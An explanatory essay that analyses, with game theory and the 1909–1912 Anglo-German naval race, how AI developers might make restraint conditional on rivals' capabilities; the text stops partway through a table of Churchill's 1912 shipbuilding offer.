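# Conditioning AI restraint on a rival's demonstrated capabilities

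## What it means to make restraint depend on a rival

Conditional restraint means holding back a capability, or its release, for as long as a stated fact about a rival remains true. Governments have tried it with battleships, nuclear tests and missiles, and AI companies have written versions of it into their policies. It responds to the worry that a company or government that slows down alone may only let someone less careful take the lead.

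Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has made a promise of this kind in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If Anthropic has an extremely capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it commits to delaying development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The delay also ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead, so its length depends partly on how fast other companies move.

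### Three kinds of rule

Anthropic's promise is a lead rule, which requires restraint only while a party is clearly ahead of every rival. A threshold rule requires restraint until the rival reaches a named level, as when a government pledges not to test a nuclear weapon until another government tests one. A matching rule keeps a party's own level in fixed proportion to its rival's, whether that level rises or falls. A navy follows a matching rule if it builds three battleships for every two its rival builds, and scraps three for every two its rival scraps.

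Matching need not involve weapons. *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical study of races to build powerful AI, includes players who follow a very simple matching rule. They take safety precautions in the first round, then copy whatever the other player did in the previous round.

Every rule of this sort has four parts: what one holds back, the trigger (the event or evidence about the rival that ends or changes the restraint), what counts as proof that the trigger has been met, and how one then responds.

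| | Matching rule | Threshold rule | Lead rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one holds back | Battleships beyond three for the rival's two | Nuclear tests | The most capable AI model |
| Trigger | The rival builds or scraps ships | Another government tests | The lead is no longer clear |
| Evidence that counts | Hulls in the rival's shipyards | Seismograph readings | One's own estimate of competitors |
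| Response | Build or scrap in proportion | Freedom to test | Freedom to go ahead |

An unreleased AI model is harder to detect than a battleship, because it sits on a company's own servers, while a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitor rules apply, and will have to use its judgement. Its lead rule applies only when there is clear evidence of a lead, so doubt tends to favour going ahead.

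The rules also differ in what happens once their conditions are met. Under the threshold rule and the lead rule in the table, the government or company regains the freedom to act but may still choose to wait. The navy has committed itself to respond, which gives its rival much more to consider.

### Between acting alone and signing a treaty

Unconditional restraint requires nothing of the rival. In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a small example, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported: the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Nothing that a competitor does can cut the wait short. (Rivals creep in even here. The wording, as Häggström (2026) quotes it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, covers each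 model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so a model that trails someone else's presumably escapes.)

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a much more demanding commitment. It had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said the company dropped the pledge because unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

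A binding agreement lies at the other extreme. The rival has to consent to it, and usually has to accept inspection and some penalty for cheating. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of frontier developers (companies whose models are among the most capable at the time), calls for a step in this direction. It requests US government support for an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

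Conditional restraint falls between unconditional restraint and a mutual agreement. The rival signs nothing and may not even have been asked to, but the restraint lasts only if the rival visibly stays below a set capability level or matches the restraint. The rival can therefore end the arrangement without breaking a promise.

### Two games

Each side in an arms race wants to beat the other, but both want to avoid the disaster that racing might bring. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, recalls in the preface to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) that a scholar who had spent a career on such subjects told him he had thought of conflict and common interest as separable until he read the book. Two simple games combine conflict with common interest, and a conditional promise works much better in one than in the other.

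In both, sides A and B each choose to hold back or race. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each cell.

The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing instead of 0. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each get if both held back.

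The assurance game, or stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only the 3 and the 4 have switched places. Each side now likes mutual restraint best, even more than winning a race against a rival who holds back. Holding back alone is still the worst outcome, so A's choice depends on what A expects B to do.

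*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the general condition. Let p be the probability, in A's eyes, that B holds back. A should hold back if

p × (both hold back) + (1 − p) × (A alone holds back)

is greater than

p × (A alone races) + (1 − p) × (both race).

With the assurance numbers this becomes 4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), which is true when p is above two-thirds. With the prisoner's dilemma numbers it becomes 3p > 4p + 2(1 − p), which no probability satisfies. Enough trust can therefore make restraint the better choice for A in the assurance game, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where trusting its rival to hold back only leads A to expect an easier win if it doesn't.

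Suppose A announces, "I will hold back as long as you do, and race as soon as you race." If B believes this, and A can see and answer B's moves quickly, B is choosing between mutual restraint and mutual racing. B prefers mutual restraint in both games, so the promise seems to work in both.

In the prisoner's dilemma, B cannot believe A's promise to hold back if B does, because once B holds back, A gets 3 by keeping its word and 4 by breaking it. B can work this out in advance, so B races, and then A does too. In the assurance game, A gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it, so B has good reason to believe the promise. A's threat to race if B races is believable in both games, because A then gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back.

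Repetition or enforcement can remove A's incentive to cheat. If the two sides meet repeatedly and B notices the cheating, A gains 1 today but loses 1 in every later round in which both race. A fine of more than 1 on racing makes it unprofitable for A to cheat a rival who is holding back. Both work by changing the payoffs, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* accordingly suggests that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may be more like a stag hunt.

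### Which game are AI developers playing?

Journalists usually describe the slowdown debate as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it a "classic" case, on the grounds that any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. But the assurance game carries the same risk, since A also gets 0 there for holding back alone. Telling the two games apart requires knowing what a developer would do if it were sure that all the others had stopped.

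The employees' statement is some evidence that many insiders would stop too, or at least slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Players in an assurance game lack common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. Still, signing requires little sacrifice, and not all of the signers decide what their companies do.

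The game may also change with the stakes. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think losing control of AI would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it too little, both race, and the prisoner's dilemma is one such case. Between these extremes are an assurance game and a lopsided case in which the leading state pauses while the one behind races to overtake it.

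Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern for two profit-seeking firms. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm can do better by changing its own plan) and their pacing strategy is not. When the risk is high, the reverse is true. At middling risk both are equilibria, much as in the stag hunt. Under the pacing strategy, the leading firm races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. This is very nearly a lead rule, and the firm follows it out of self-interest, without having promised anyone to do so.

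The players may not want mutual restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both take the unsafe option in a round earn 2 each, against 1 each if both play safe. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Promises of restraint do not help within a single round, because both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual racing is therefore worse for both once the risk of disaster passes about 13%. Two developers who disagree about that risk may also disagree about whether mutual restraint is better than racing.

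*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. The criticism is fair, since real restraint comes in degrees and a company can neglect safety without ever deciding to. The payoff tables are still useful for the narrower task of finding which payoff a given promise depends on.

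### When a rival believes a promise

A promise or threat is credible if carrying it out will still be worthwhile for the speaker when the time comes, and the speaker's sincerity when making it does not matter much.

Anthropic's old pause pledge shows the difficulty. The pledge would have hurt the company most if it had had to pause while competitors continued. Anthropic wrote in the revised policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it gave up the pledge anyway because it had come to think that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by a member of Anthropic's staff who took significant responsibility for the change, points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, even though the pledge looked unconditional.

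A lead rule is easier to believe than a promise to hold back in a close race, because it requires developers to delay only when they would lose little by waiting. But it lapses when the race is close, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners. A promise that still applied then would be more useful, but it would be hard to believe unless developers stood to lose a lot by breaking it.

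In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) commits Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, so that they can check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. These evaluators can tell a rival whether Anthropic has kept its word so far, but the only incentive they give Anthropic to keep it next year is the embarrassment of being caught breaking it.

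### Four questions for every case

1. Can the side that holds back see the trigger? The time between a rival's reaching a level and one's learning of it is the detection lag, and Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain. The opposite error is a false alarm, a trigger that fires although the rival has not done what the rule names. Even one's own level can be hard to see. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. It will hardly do better with a competitor's.

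2. Will that side keep its promise? This means comparing the payoffs at the moment when the promise falls due, including whatever penalty or loss of future cooperation would follow a breach.

3. What does the rule invite the rival to do? A threshold tempts a rival to stop just short of it, or to cross it in secret. A lead rule gives the follower time to catch up, and a follower that wants the leader to go on waiting has a reason to hide its progress. Under a matching rule the rival knows that each ship it builds will bring more ships against it, which may deter it or may just make both fleets larger.

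4. What does it cost to be second? In the tables this is the 0 that A gets for holding back alone. Raise it to 1 in the assurance game, and A needs to be only half sure of B instead of two-thirds sure. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the same point about states in the 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*: cooperation is likelier when being exploited costs little. A government that could survive a rival's surprise can afford to wait for proof of it, while one that could not will be inclined to act on a rumour.

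## When a conditional promise holds: the game worked through

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, A's promise to hold back can be worth keeping if the game is repeated, A cares enough about the future, and B notices cheating soon enough.

### Repeated play and the detection lag

Suppose that in each round a side gets T = 5 for racing alone, R = 3 if both hold back, P = 1 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. Both follow the strictest possible rule, a grim trigger, under which each side holds back until the other races and then races forever.

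The calculation needs two more numbers. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the value now of one unit of payoff in the next round. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now. A low d can mean that A is impatient or that A doubts there will be a next round. The detection lag k is the number of rounds A can race before B reacts.

If A keeps its promise, it gets R in every round. Adding up the discounted payoffs gives

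R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

If A cheats, it gets T for k rounds and P ever after, which is worth

T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) + d^k × P/(1 − d).

The first part is an endless stream of T with everything after round k cut off. The second is an endless stream of P that starts k rounds from now. Multiply both totals by (1 − d), and keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when

R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + d^k × P,

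which rearranges to

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The left side is how much A values a payoff at the moment of discovery, relative to the same payoff today. On the right, the numerator is A's extra gain in each round before B finds out (5 − 3 = 2), and the denominator is how far A's payoff falls once B does (5 − 1 = 4). So A must value payoffs at discovery at least half as much as payoffs today. This requires d to be at least 0.50 when k = 1, and at least 0.84 (the fourth root of one-half) when k = 4.

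If a round is three months, k = 4 means that B needs a year to notice, and A must value payoffs a year away at least half as much as today's. A developer that is otherwise perfectly patient fails this test if it thinks the race will probably be over within a year, because it expects to have won or lost before B can punish it.

The payoff of 0 for holding back alone does not appear in the formula because the side that cheats never receives it. B receives it for k rounds, however, and may refuse the arrangement for that reason.

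The formula also favors conditional restraint somewhat by assuming that A's head start disappears as soon as B begins to race. If A instead keeps some of its lead and earns 2 in every later round, the fraction rises to two-thirds, and with k = 4 the discount factor must be at least 0.90. If the lead is worth 3 a round or more, A won't keep its word, however patient it is.

### Two firms and a shared disaster

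Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms, with a lasting head start and a shared risk of disaster. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit, disaster can strike at any time, at a rate that may rise the further capability exceeds the limit, and it ends both firms' profits for good.

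A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's, so both earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing. The firms ignore the harm a disaster would do to anyone else.

Whether they race or pace depends on the effective hazard, the paper's term for the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as attractive as it is under the actual, changing rate. Joint pacing becomes an equilibrium once the effective hazard reaches (1 − g)(α − β). Racing whatever happens stops being an equilibrium once the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

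The cutoffs depend on how much profit growth a firm gives up by pacing. A firm that races gains capability faster by 1 − g than one that paces. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is what each gives up when both pace. A firm that paces alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. So there is a range of risk high enough to justify pacing together but too low to justify pacing alone.

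In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one-half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, and both firms would prefer to pace. Yet a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races chooses to race at once. It gets 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit by doing so, about 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it would get by slowing until the rival catches up.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, and firms that merely keep up with it give up less. Patience also helps when the risk grows with distance, since a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race.

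The paper then assumes that the firms cannot see each other's undeployed work. A new capability becomes public, and begins to earn money and cause danger, only after a deployment lag L. Each firm paces as long as everything it sees of its rival is consistent with pacing, and otherwise races. A firm that cheats can therefore run at full speed for a time L and build a lead of L(1 − g). This lead is permanent because the rival can then match the cheater's speed but never exceed it.

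At middling risk, pacing survives only if the lag is shorter than a certain maximum. With the numbers above, and a hazard that stays constant once the firms pass the safety line, the paper's equations give these limits:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. Raising the hazard from 0.7 to 0.9 triples the lag the firms can tolerate. Once the hazard is high enough, a firm paces even if it can see nothing of its rival's capabilities, because it would not want to race, whatever its rival did. Joint racing, though, remains an equilibrium at every lag.

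The game's weakest assumption is probably that a hidden model is harmless and useless until its release. Real developers use unreleased models in their own research, so a hidden lead could grow faster than the paper allows. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress early, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the company.

### Why each firm would rather stop second

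In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why two firms, each willing to pause if the other does, might still fail to stop.

Here each firm runs at full speed until it stops, and it cannot start again. News that one has stopped reaches the other after a random delay. The news is always true, but a firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. Meanwhile, the firm that stopped falls behind its rival and still shares the risk of disaster.

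If news travels too slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain sooner or later. In a simple case the average delay must be shorter than

(λ − α + β)/(rα),

where λ is the constant disaster rate, r is the rate at which firms discount the future, and α and β mean what they did before. With λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the longest tolerable average delay is 15 units of time. More danger lengthens it and impatience shortens it. (Slow news does not doom the firms outright. Other equilibria, in which both stop, survive alongside the race.)

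If news travels faster than that, both firms eventually stop in this simple case, but each would like the other to stop first, because the one that stops second has a lead for as long as the news takes to arrive. If the news is fast enough, this advantage is too small to hold out for, and the firms go only a little further than they would if they could see each other perfectly.

A lag therefore does damage in both papers, by delaying the punishment for racing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and the reward for stopping in *Racing to Ruin*.

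Faster news can make things worse when the firms distrust each other. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise the rival will never stop. With the same numbers as before, two rational firms can still agree to stop together on a set date if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units of time. (Such a small chance is enough because the disaster in this example is so bad.) When the delay is shorter, each firm is tempted to race past the date and wait for proof that the other has stopped, because the proof would come soon. Every equilibrium is then a race to disaster, unless the delay is below roughly 0.56. Below that level, a firm is willing to stop first, since a rational rival will follow almost at once.

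So two rivals who already trust each other a little, and who plan to stop at the same moment, might do better with poor monitoring of each other than with fairly good monitoring. I would not base a policy on this result, because it changes if the rivals trust each other less or more, but it does undermine the assumption that extra transparency always helps.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates what restraint achieves when no lab can respond to it. Each of three labs commits a fixed share of its computing power to research for the whole "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would stretch it to 69 months and cut that chance to about 4%. If only one lab adopts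 the slower pace, the others slow down only partway, and the world gets only part of the benefit. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison is more informative than the figures themselves.

### A threshold rule from the rival's side

A threshold rule gives the rival a choice that neither of Fudenberg and Koh's papers includes. Say the leader is at level 10 and promises to stay there until the rival shows level 10. The rival is at 9 and gains a level every three months. The leader's information is six months old.

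| Month | Rival's true level if it carries on | What the leader sees | What the leader sees if the rival quietly stops at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 12 | 10 | 9 |

The rival can stop at 9 and invite the leader to check. The leader then has to stay at 10 for as long as the rival likes. If the leader wanted safety above all, this is a success, since both have stopped and the leader is still ahead. But the rival can use the time to buy chips, hire researchers and win customers, none of which counts towards its level, and then resume its advance better prepared.

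Or the rival can carry on in secret. Until month 9, the leader sees what it would see if the rival had quietly stopped. It then learns that the rival has reached level 10, but by then the rival is at 12. If the two advance at the same speed from then on, the leader stays two levels behind. If the leader instead advances one level every two months, it catches up after a year, when both are at 16. By holding back, the leader has lost its lead and ended up in a faster race at a more dangerous level.

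The size of the surprise is the detection lag divided by the time the rival needs for each level. Here that is six months divided by three months, or two levels. If the rival speeds up to one level a month, it will be at level 16 when the leader finds out.

The leader could protect itself by promising to wait only until the rival shows level 8. That news arrives in month 3, when the rival is really at 10, so the two resume the race even. But a rival that would willingly have stopped at 9 has now set off a race without meaning to, because it would have had to stop at 7 to keep the leader waiting. The longer the lag, the more restraint the leader has to give up to be safe from surprise.

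### False alarms

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, a firm's news may arrive late but is never wrong. Real evidence about a rival is often wrong, and strict rules work poorly when it is.

Suppose that in the repeated game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a lag of one round, there is a 5% chance each round that one side wrongly concludes the other has raced. Under the grim trigger, the first such mistake ends restraint forever. Restraint then lasts 20 rounds on average and has only an 8% chance of surviving 50, even though nobody cheats.

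False alarms also make cheating slightly more tempting, because a side that expects the arrangement to collapse anyway has less to lose. If q is the chance of a false alarm in each round, the condition becomes d(1 − q) ≥ ½. With q at 5%, the lowest workable d rises from 0.50 to 0.53.

Copying the other side's last move (tit for tat) is gentler, but one mistake can affect many later rounds. If A wrongly believes B raced, A races in response. B then races in the next round, just as A returns to restraint, and A races again in the round after that. They alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0, which average 2.5 each instead of 3. Later mistakes may restore mutual restraint or lead to mutual racing. If both sides misread each other equally often, however rarely, the long-run average is 2.25.

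A more forgiving rule avoids most of this, but a rival can exploit it. There are several ways to forgive:

- **Let some offences go.** Suppose A races once and then behaves. It gains 2 at first, and in the next round gets 0 instead of 3 unless B lets it off. If B forgives more than a third of the time, A's expected loss is less than 2, so cheating pays even if A is very patient.
- **Wait for two alarms in a row.** False alarms now end restraint only once in 420 rounds on average. But a rival who knows the rule can race in every second round, and will average 4 while the patient side averages 1.5.
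- **Punish for a fixed time.** One round of mutual racing costs A 2 tomorrow against a gain of 2 today, which deters nobody who discounts the future at all. Two rounds are enough if d is at least 0.62, and each false alarm then costs both sides 4.

B could also investigate before it reacts, but the time this takes adds to the detection lag. If investigating lengthens the lag from one round to four, the discount factor that restraint requires goes back up from 0.50 to 0.84. A side has to choose between acting quickly on poor evidence and waiting for better evidence, and the choice is hardest where a few months' lead may decide the race.

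### Can knowing a rival's level raise the danger?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early formal model of an AI race, found that the danger increases the more the teams know about each other's capabilities, and even about their own.

Each team has a level of capability and chooses once how much safety to build in, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. The model also includes enmity between competitors, as described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

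Suppose two such enemies know that one is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win with any level below 0.4, and it will choose one because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader is secure only if its safety level is no higher than its lead of 0.1, and at that level the risk of disaster is 90%.

Now let each team's capability fall anywhere between 0 and 2 with equal likelihood. Solving the model for that case gives three results:

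| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own level | 0% |
| Only their own level | 33% |
| Both levels | 42% |

A small cut in safety only slightly improves a side's chance of winning when nobody knows who is ahead, but it decides the race when both sides know that it is close.

Knowledge can help even here. A quarter of the time the gap is wider than 1, and the leader takes every precaution because it knows that it cannot lose. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) compares unknown, private and public capabilities in a related model. It finds that discovering that rivals are far apart helps, while discovering that they are close does harm. A lead rule follows the same logic, since it requires caution only when the gap is wide.

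The larger limitation is that the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. No team can reward a rival's restraint or punish a breach, so the model leaves out the main benefit of watching a rival. The finding gives good reason to worry about publishing capability rankings among bitter rivals who have no arrangement, but it is weak evidence against monitoring an existing one.

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, states have more reason to pause when they are less sure how much capability superintelligence would require, since neither can count on winning a race to build it.

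Gan calculates that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. None could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk that its own research added. Gan notes that in practice, open releases come late, leave things out and also reach foreign rivals.

### Promises that enforce themselves

Repetition makes a promise believable because the promiser risks losing future benefits by breaking it. A device that carries out the promise automatically would make it believable even in a game played only once. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet showed how in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010).

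Each side hands over a device that chooses its move after inspecting the other side's device. Suppose B's device holds back if A's device is an exact copy of it, and races otherwise. If A submits the copy, both hold back and A gets 3. If A submits anything else, B races and A gets at most 1. So A submits the copy, and a single round of the prisoner's dilemma ends in mutual restraint. Under the general theorem, the players in any two-player game of this sort can reach any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

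That leaves the problem of private information, since a device cannot respond to a capability it cannot detect. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) adds devices that reveal their owner's private information only to a device that will do the same. Two developers could use them to show each other their true capabilities without either having to go first.

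The theory fits two computer programs that can read each other's code. It fits companies and states much less well:

- The other side must be able to read the whole device. A company can publish its policy, but a rival cannot rule out a private understanding among its directors.
- The owner must be unable to overrule it. Anthropic could rewrite its pause pledge, and did. A state has no court above it that could hold it to its word.
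- Whatever the device reveals must be checkable. Otherwise a developer can present its second-best model as its best.

A contract with heavy penalties comes closest, at least between companies that answer to the same courts. Such a commitment could be valuable. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off, and that commitment devices can sometimes help.

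### People and language models in the same race

All of these models assume players who calculate. Fernández Domingos and Han tested real ones in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, with 338 people recruited online. Each played a company racing one other company, and in each round both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. The payoffs per round were:

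| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Play Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that had gone furthest won 100, or 50 in a tie. A winner risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk, whereas the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's papers is shared.

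Both of the main predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

The rival's last move did predict them. Among players who were level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Many people were following something like a matching rule, though no one had suggested it to them.

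The evidence on position is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played Safe, a player's odds of playing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. That result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out how each person played the first round. After a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead was no longer linked to lower odds of playing Unsafe. The researchers chose all of these analyses after seeing the data, and they warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect.

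Unlike developers, the players could also see their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk exactly, with almost no lag and no false alarms. Even so, unsafe play was common in every group, and it tended to provoke more unsafe play.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and extended it to races between up to five companies. Before interpreting any choices, they tested whether the models understood the game. Some could recite the rules well but still lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the expected payoffs. Relabeling the two options or supplying the correct arithmetic could change a model's later choices, even though the game was the same.

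Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play reacted quite differently to risk, to the rival's moves and to being behind, so there was no common machine strategy to compare with the human one. Adding competitors did not steadily raise or lower the rate of Unsafe play. A race between several companies also complicates any matching rule, because there is no single rival to copy. A company that matches its most reckless competitor will race as soon as any competitor does, even if all the others hold back.

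## Naval matching rules, 1909 to 1938

Britain had several naval rivals, and for a generation it followed a two-power standard instead of choosing one rival to match. The government adopted the standard alongside the Naval Defence Act of 1889, and it required the Royal Navy to be at least as strong as the next two strongest navies combined. In 1889 those belonged to France and Russia, which soon became allies, so Britain might really have to fight both at once.

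Germany then built a fleet. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, told Parliament that Germany now had the strongest navy on the Continent, under a single government and close to Britain's shores. He said that a fleet measured against the two largest European navies combined would therefore be too small for safety. Defenders of the two-power standard had begun counting the United States as one of the two powers, and Churchill thought the rule had lost much of its good sense as a result. The speech is printed in Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1912-13* (1912).

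For some years the Admiralty had in fact been building to a different rule, a 60% lead over Germany in dreadnoughts. Dreadnoughts were battleships armed mainly with heavy guns of a single size, like HMS Dreadnought of 1906, and they outclassed all older battleships. The counts below include battlecruisers, which were faster but had thinner armour. The 60% lead was a matching rule, with sixteen British ships for every ten German ones, but Churchill did not promise to keep the ratio there. Britain could manage with 60% only because it had so many good older battleships, and he warned that the margin would have to rise as those ships lost their value.

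### The scare of 1909

In the winter of 1908–09 the Admiralty came to believe Germany was secretly building warships faster than its published programme allowed. It suspected German firms of stockpiling guns, armour and gun mountings, which took a long time to make, before the German parliament had approved the money for the ships. If so, Germany could finish a battleship sooner after laying it down, and Britain would get less warning.

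Churchill's predecessor, Reginald McKenna, raised these fears in the House of Commons in March 1909. According to a cabled report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, he forecast that Germany would complete 13 dreadnoughts by 1911 instead of 9, and perhaps four more by April 1912. Britain would have 16 in 1911. He also told MPs that other powers fixed the limits of the British navy, which is a fair description of a matching rule.

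The government had ordered only two dreadnoughts the year before. The Conservative opposition now demanded eight, with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", while Churchill and others in the Liberal cabinet who wanted to save money thought four were enough. The cabinet agreed to build four at once and four more if foreign building made them necessary. McKenna invoked this condition within months, announcing in July that he had examined foreign shipbuilding and wanted all eight. By then Austria-Hungary and Italy were also planning dreadnoughts, which gave him an argument that did not depend on Germany.

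Germany had not sped up. Counting ships by the dates on which they entered service gives these totals:

| | Forecast of March 1909 | German dreadnoughts in service |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1911 | 13 | 9 |
| April 1912 | Up to 17 | 9 |

The Admiralty had expected nine German dreadnoughts before the scare began. In a 1912 account, also in Papers Past, a critic complained that Germany still had only five in February 1911, and that McKenna had nevertheless told MPs in 1910 that he had nothing to withdraw.

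A matching rule that requires a 60% lead magnifies any error in counting the rival's ships. Britain would need about 27 battleships to keep that lead over 17 German ones, but only about 14 to keep it over 9. Overcounting the German fleet by eight ships would therefore justify about 13 extra British ones.

In March 1909 the German ambassador told the British government that Germany would not have 13 dreadnoughts before the end of 1912. This proved correct, as Germany had 13 then. But the assurance was only spoken, and Germany had not agreed to Britain's suggestion that each side let the other's naval attachés see the progress of its shipbuilding.

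Some of the Admiralty's evidence was sound. Germany had promised two of its 1909 ships to builders before the vote, apparently to get a better price, and its arms firms could produce far more guns and armour than before. The Admiralty's mistake was to assume that the German navy was building as much as German industry could. When an MP asked Churchill in 1912 whether he stood by McKenna's claim that Germany was building almost as fast as Britain, Churchill replied that McKenna had meant the potential rate, not the actual one, as Hansard (1912) records. That defence would work for almost any false alarm, because a rival cannot disprove a claim about its potential by building less.

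The extra ships proved useful, since all eight were in the fleet when war came in 1914. Until then, they did nothing to calm either country. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Germans feared an imminent British attack while the British suspected secret German shipbuilding.

### Churchill's offer of March 1912

As First Lord, Churchill tried to make Britain's responses predictable. Germany's existing navy law provided for 12 new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) over the next six years, and he expected Germany to add more. He therefore told the Commons, and with it Berlin, what Britain would do in each case:

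| Germany lays down | Britain lays down | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (the existing law) | 21 | 1.75 |
| 14 | 25 | 1.79 |
| 15 | 27 | 1.80 |

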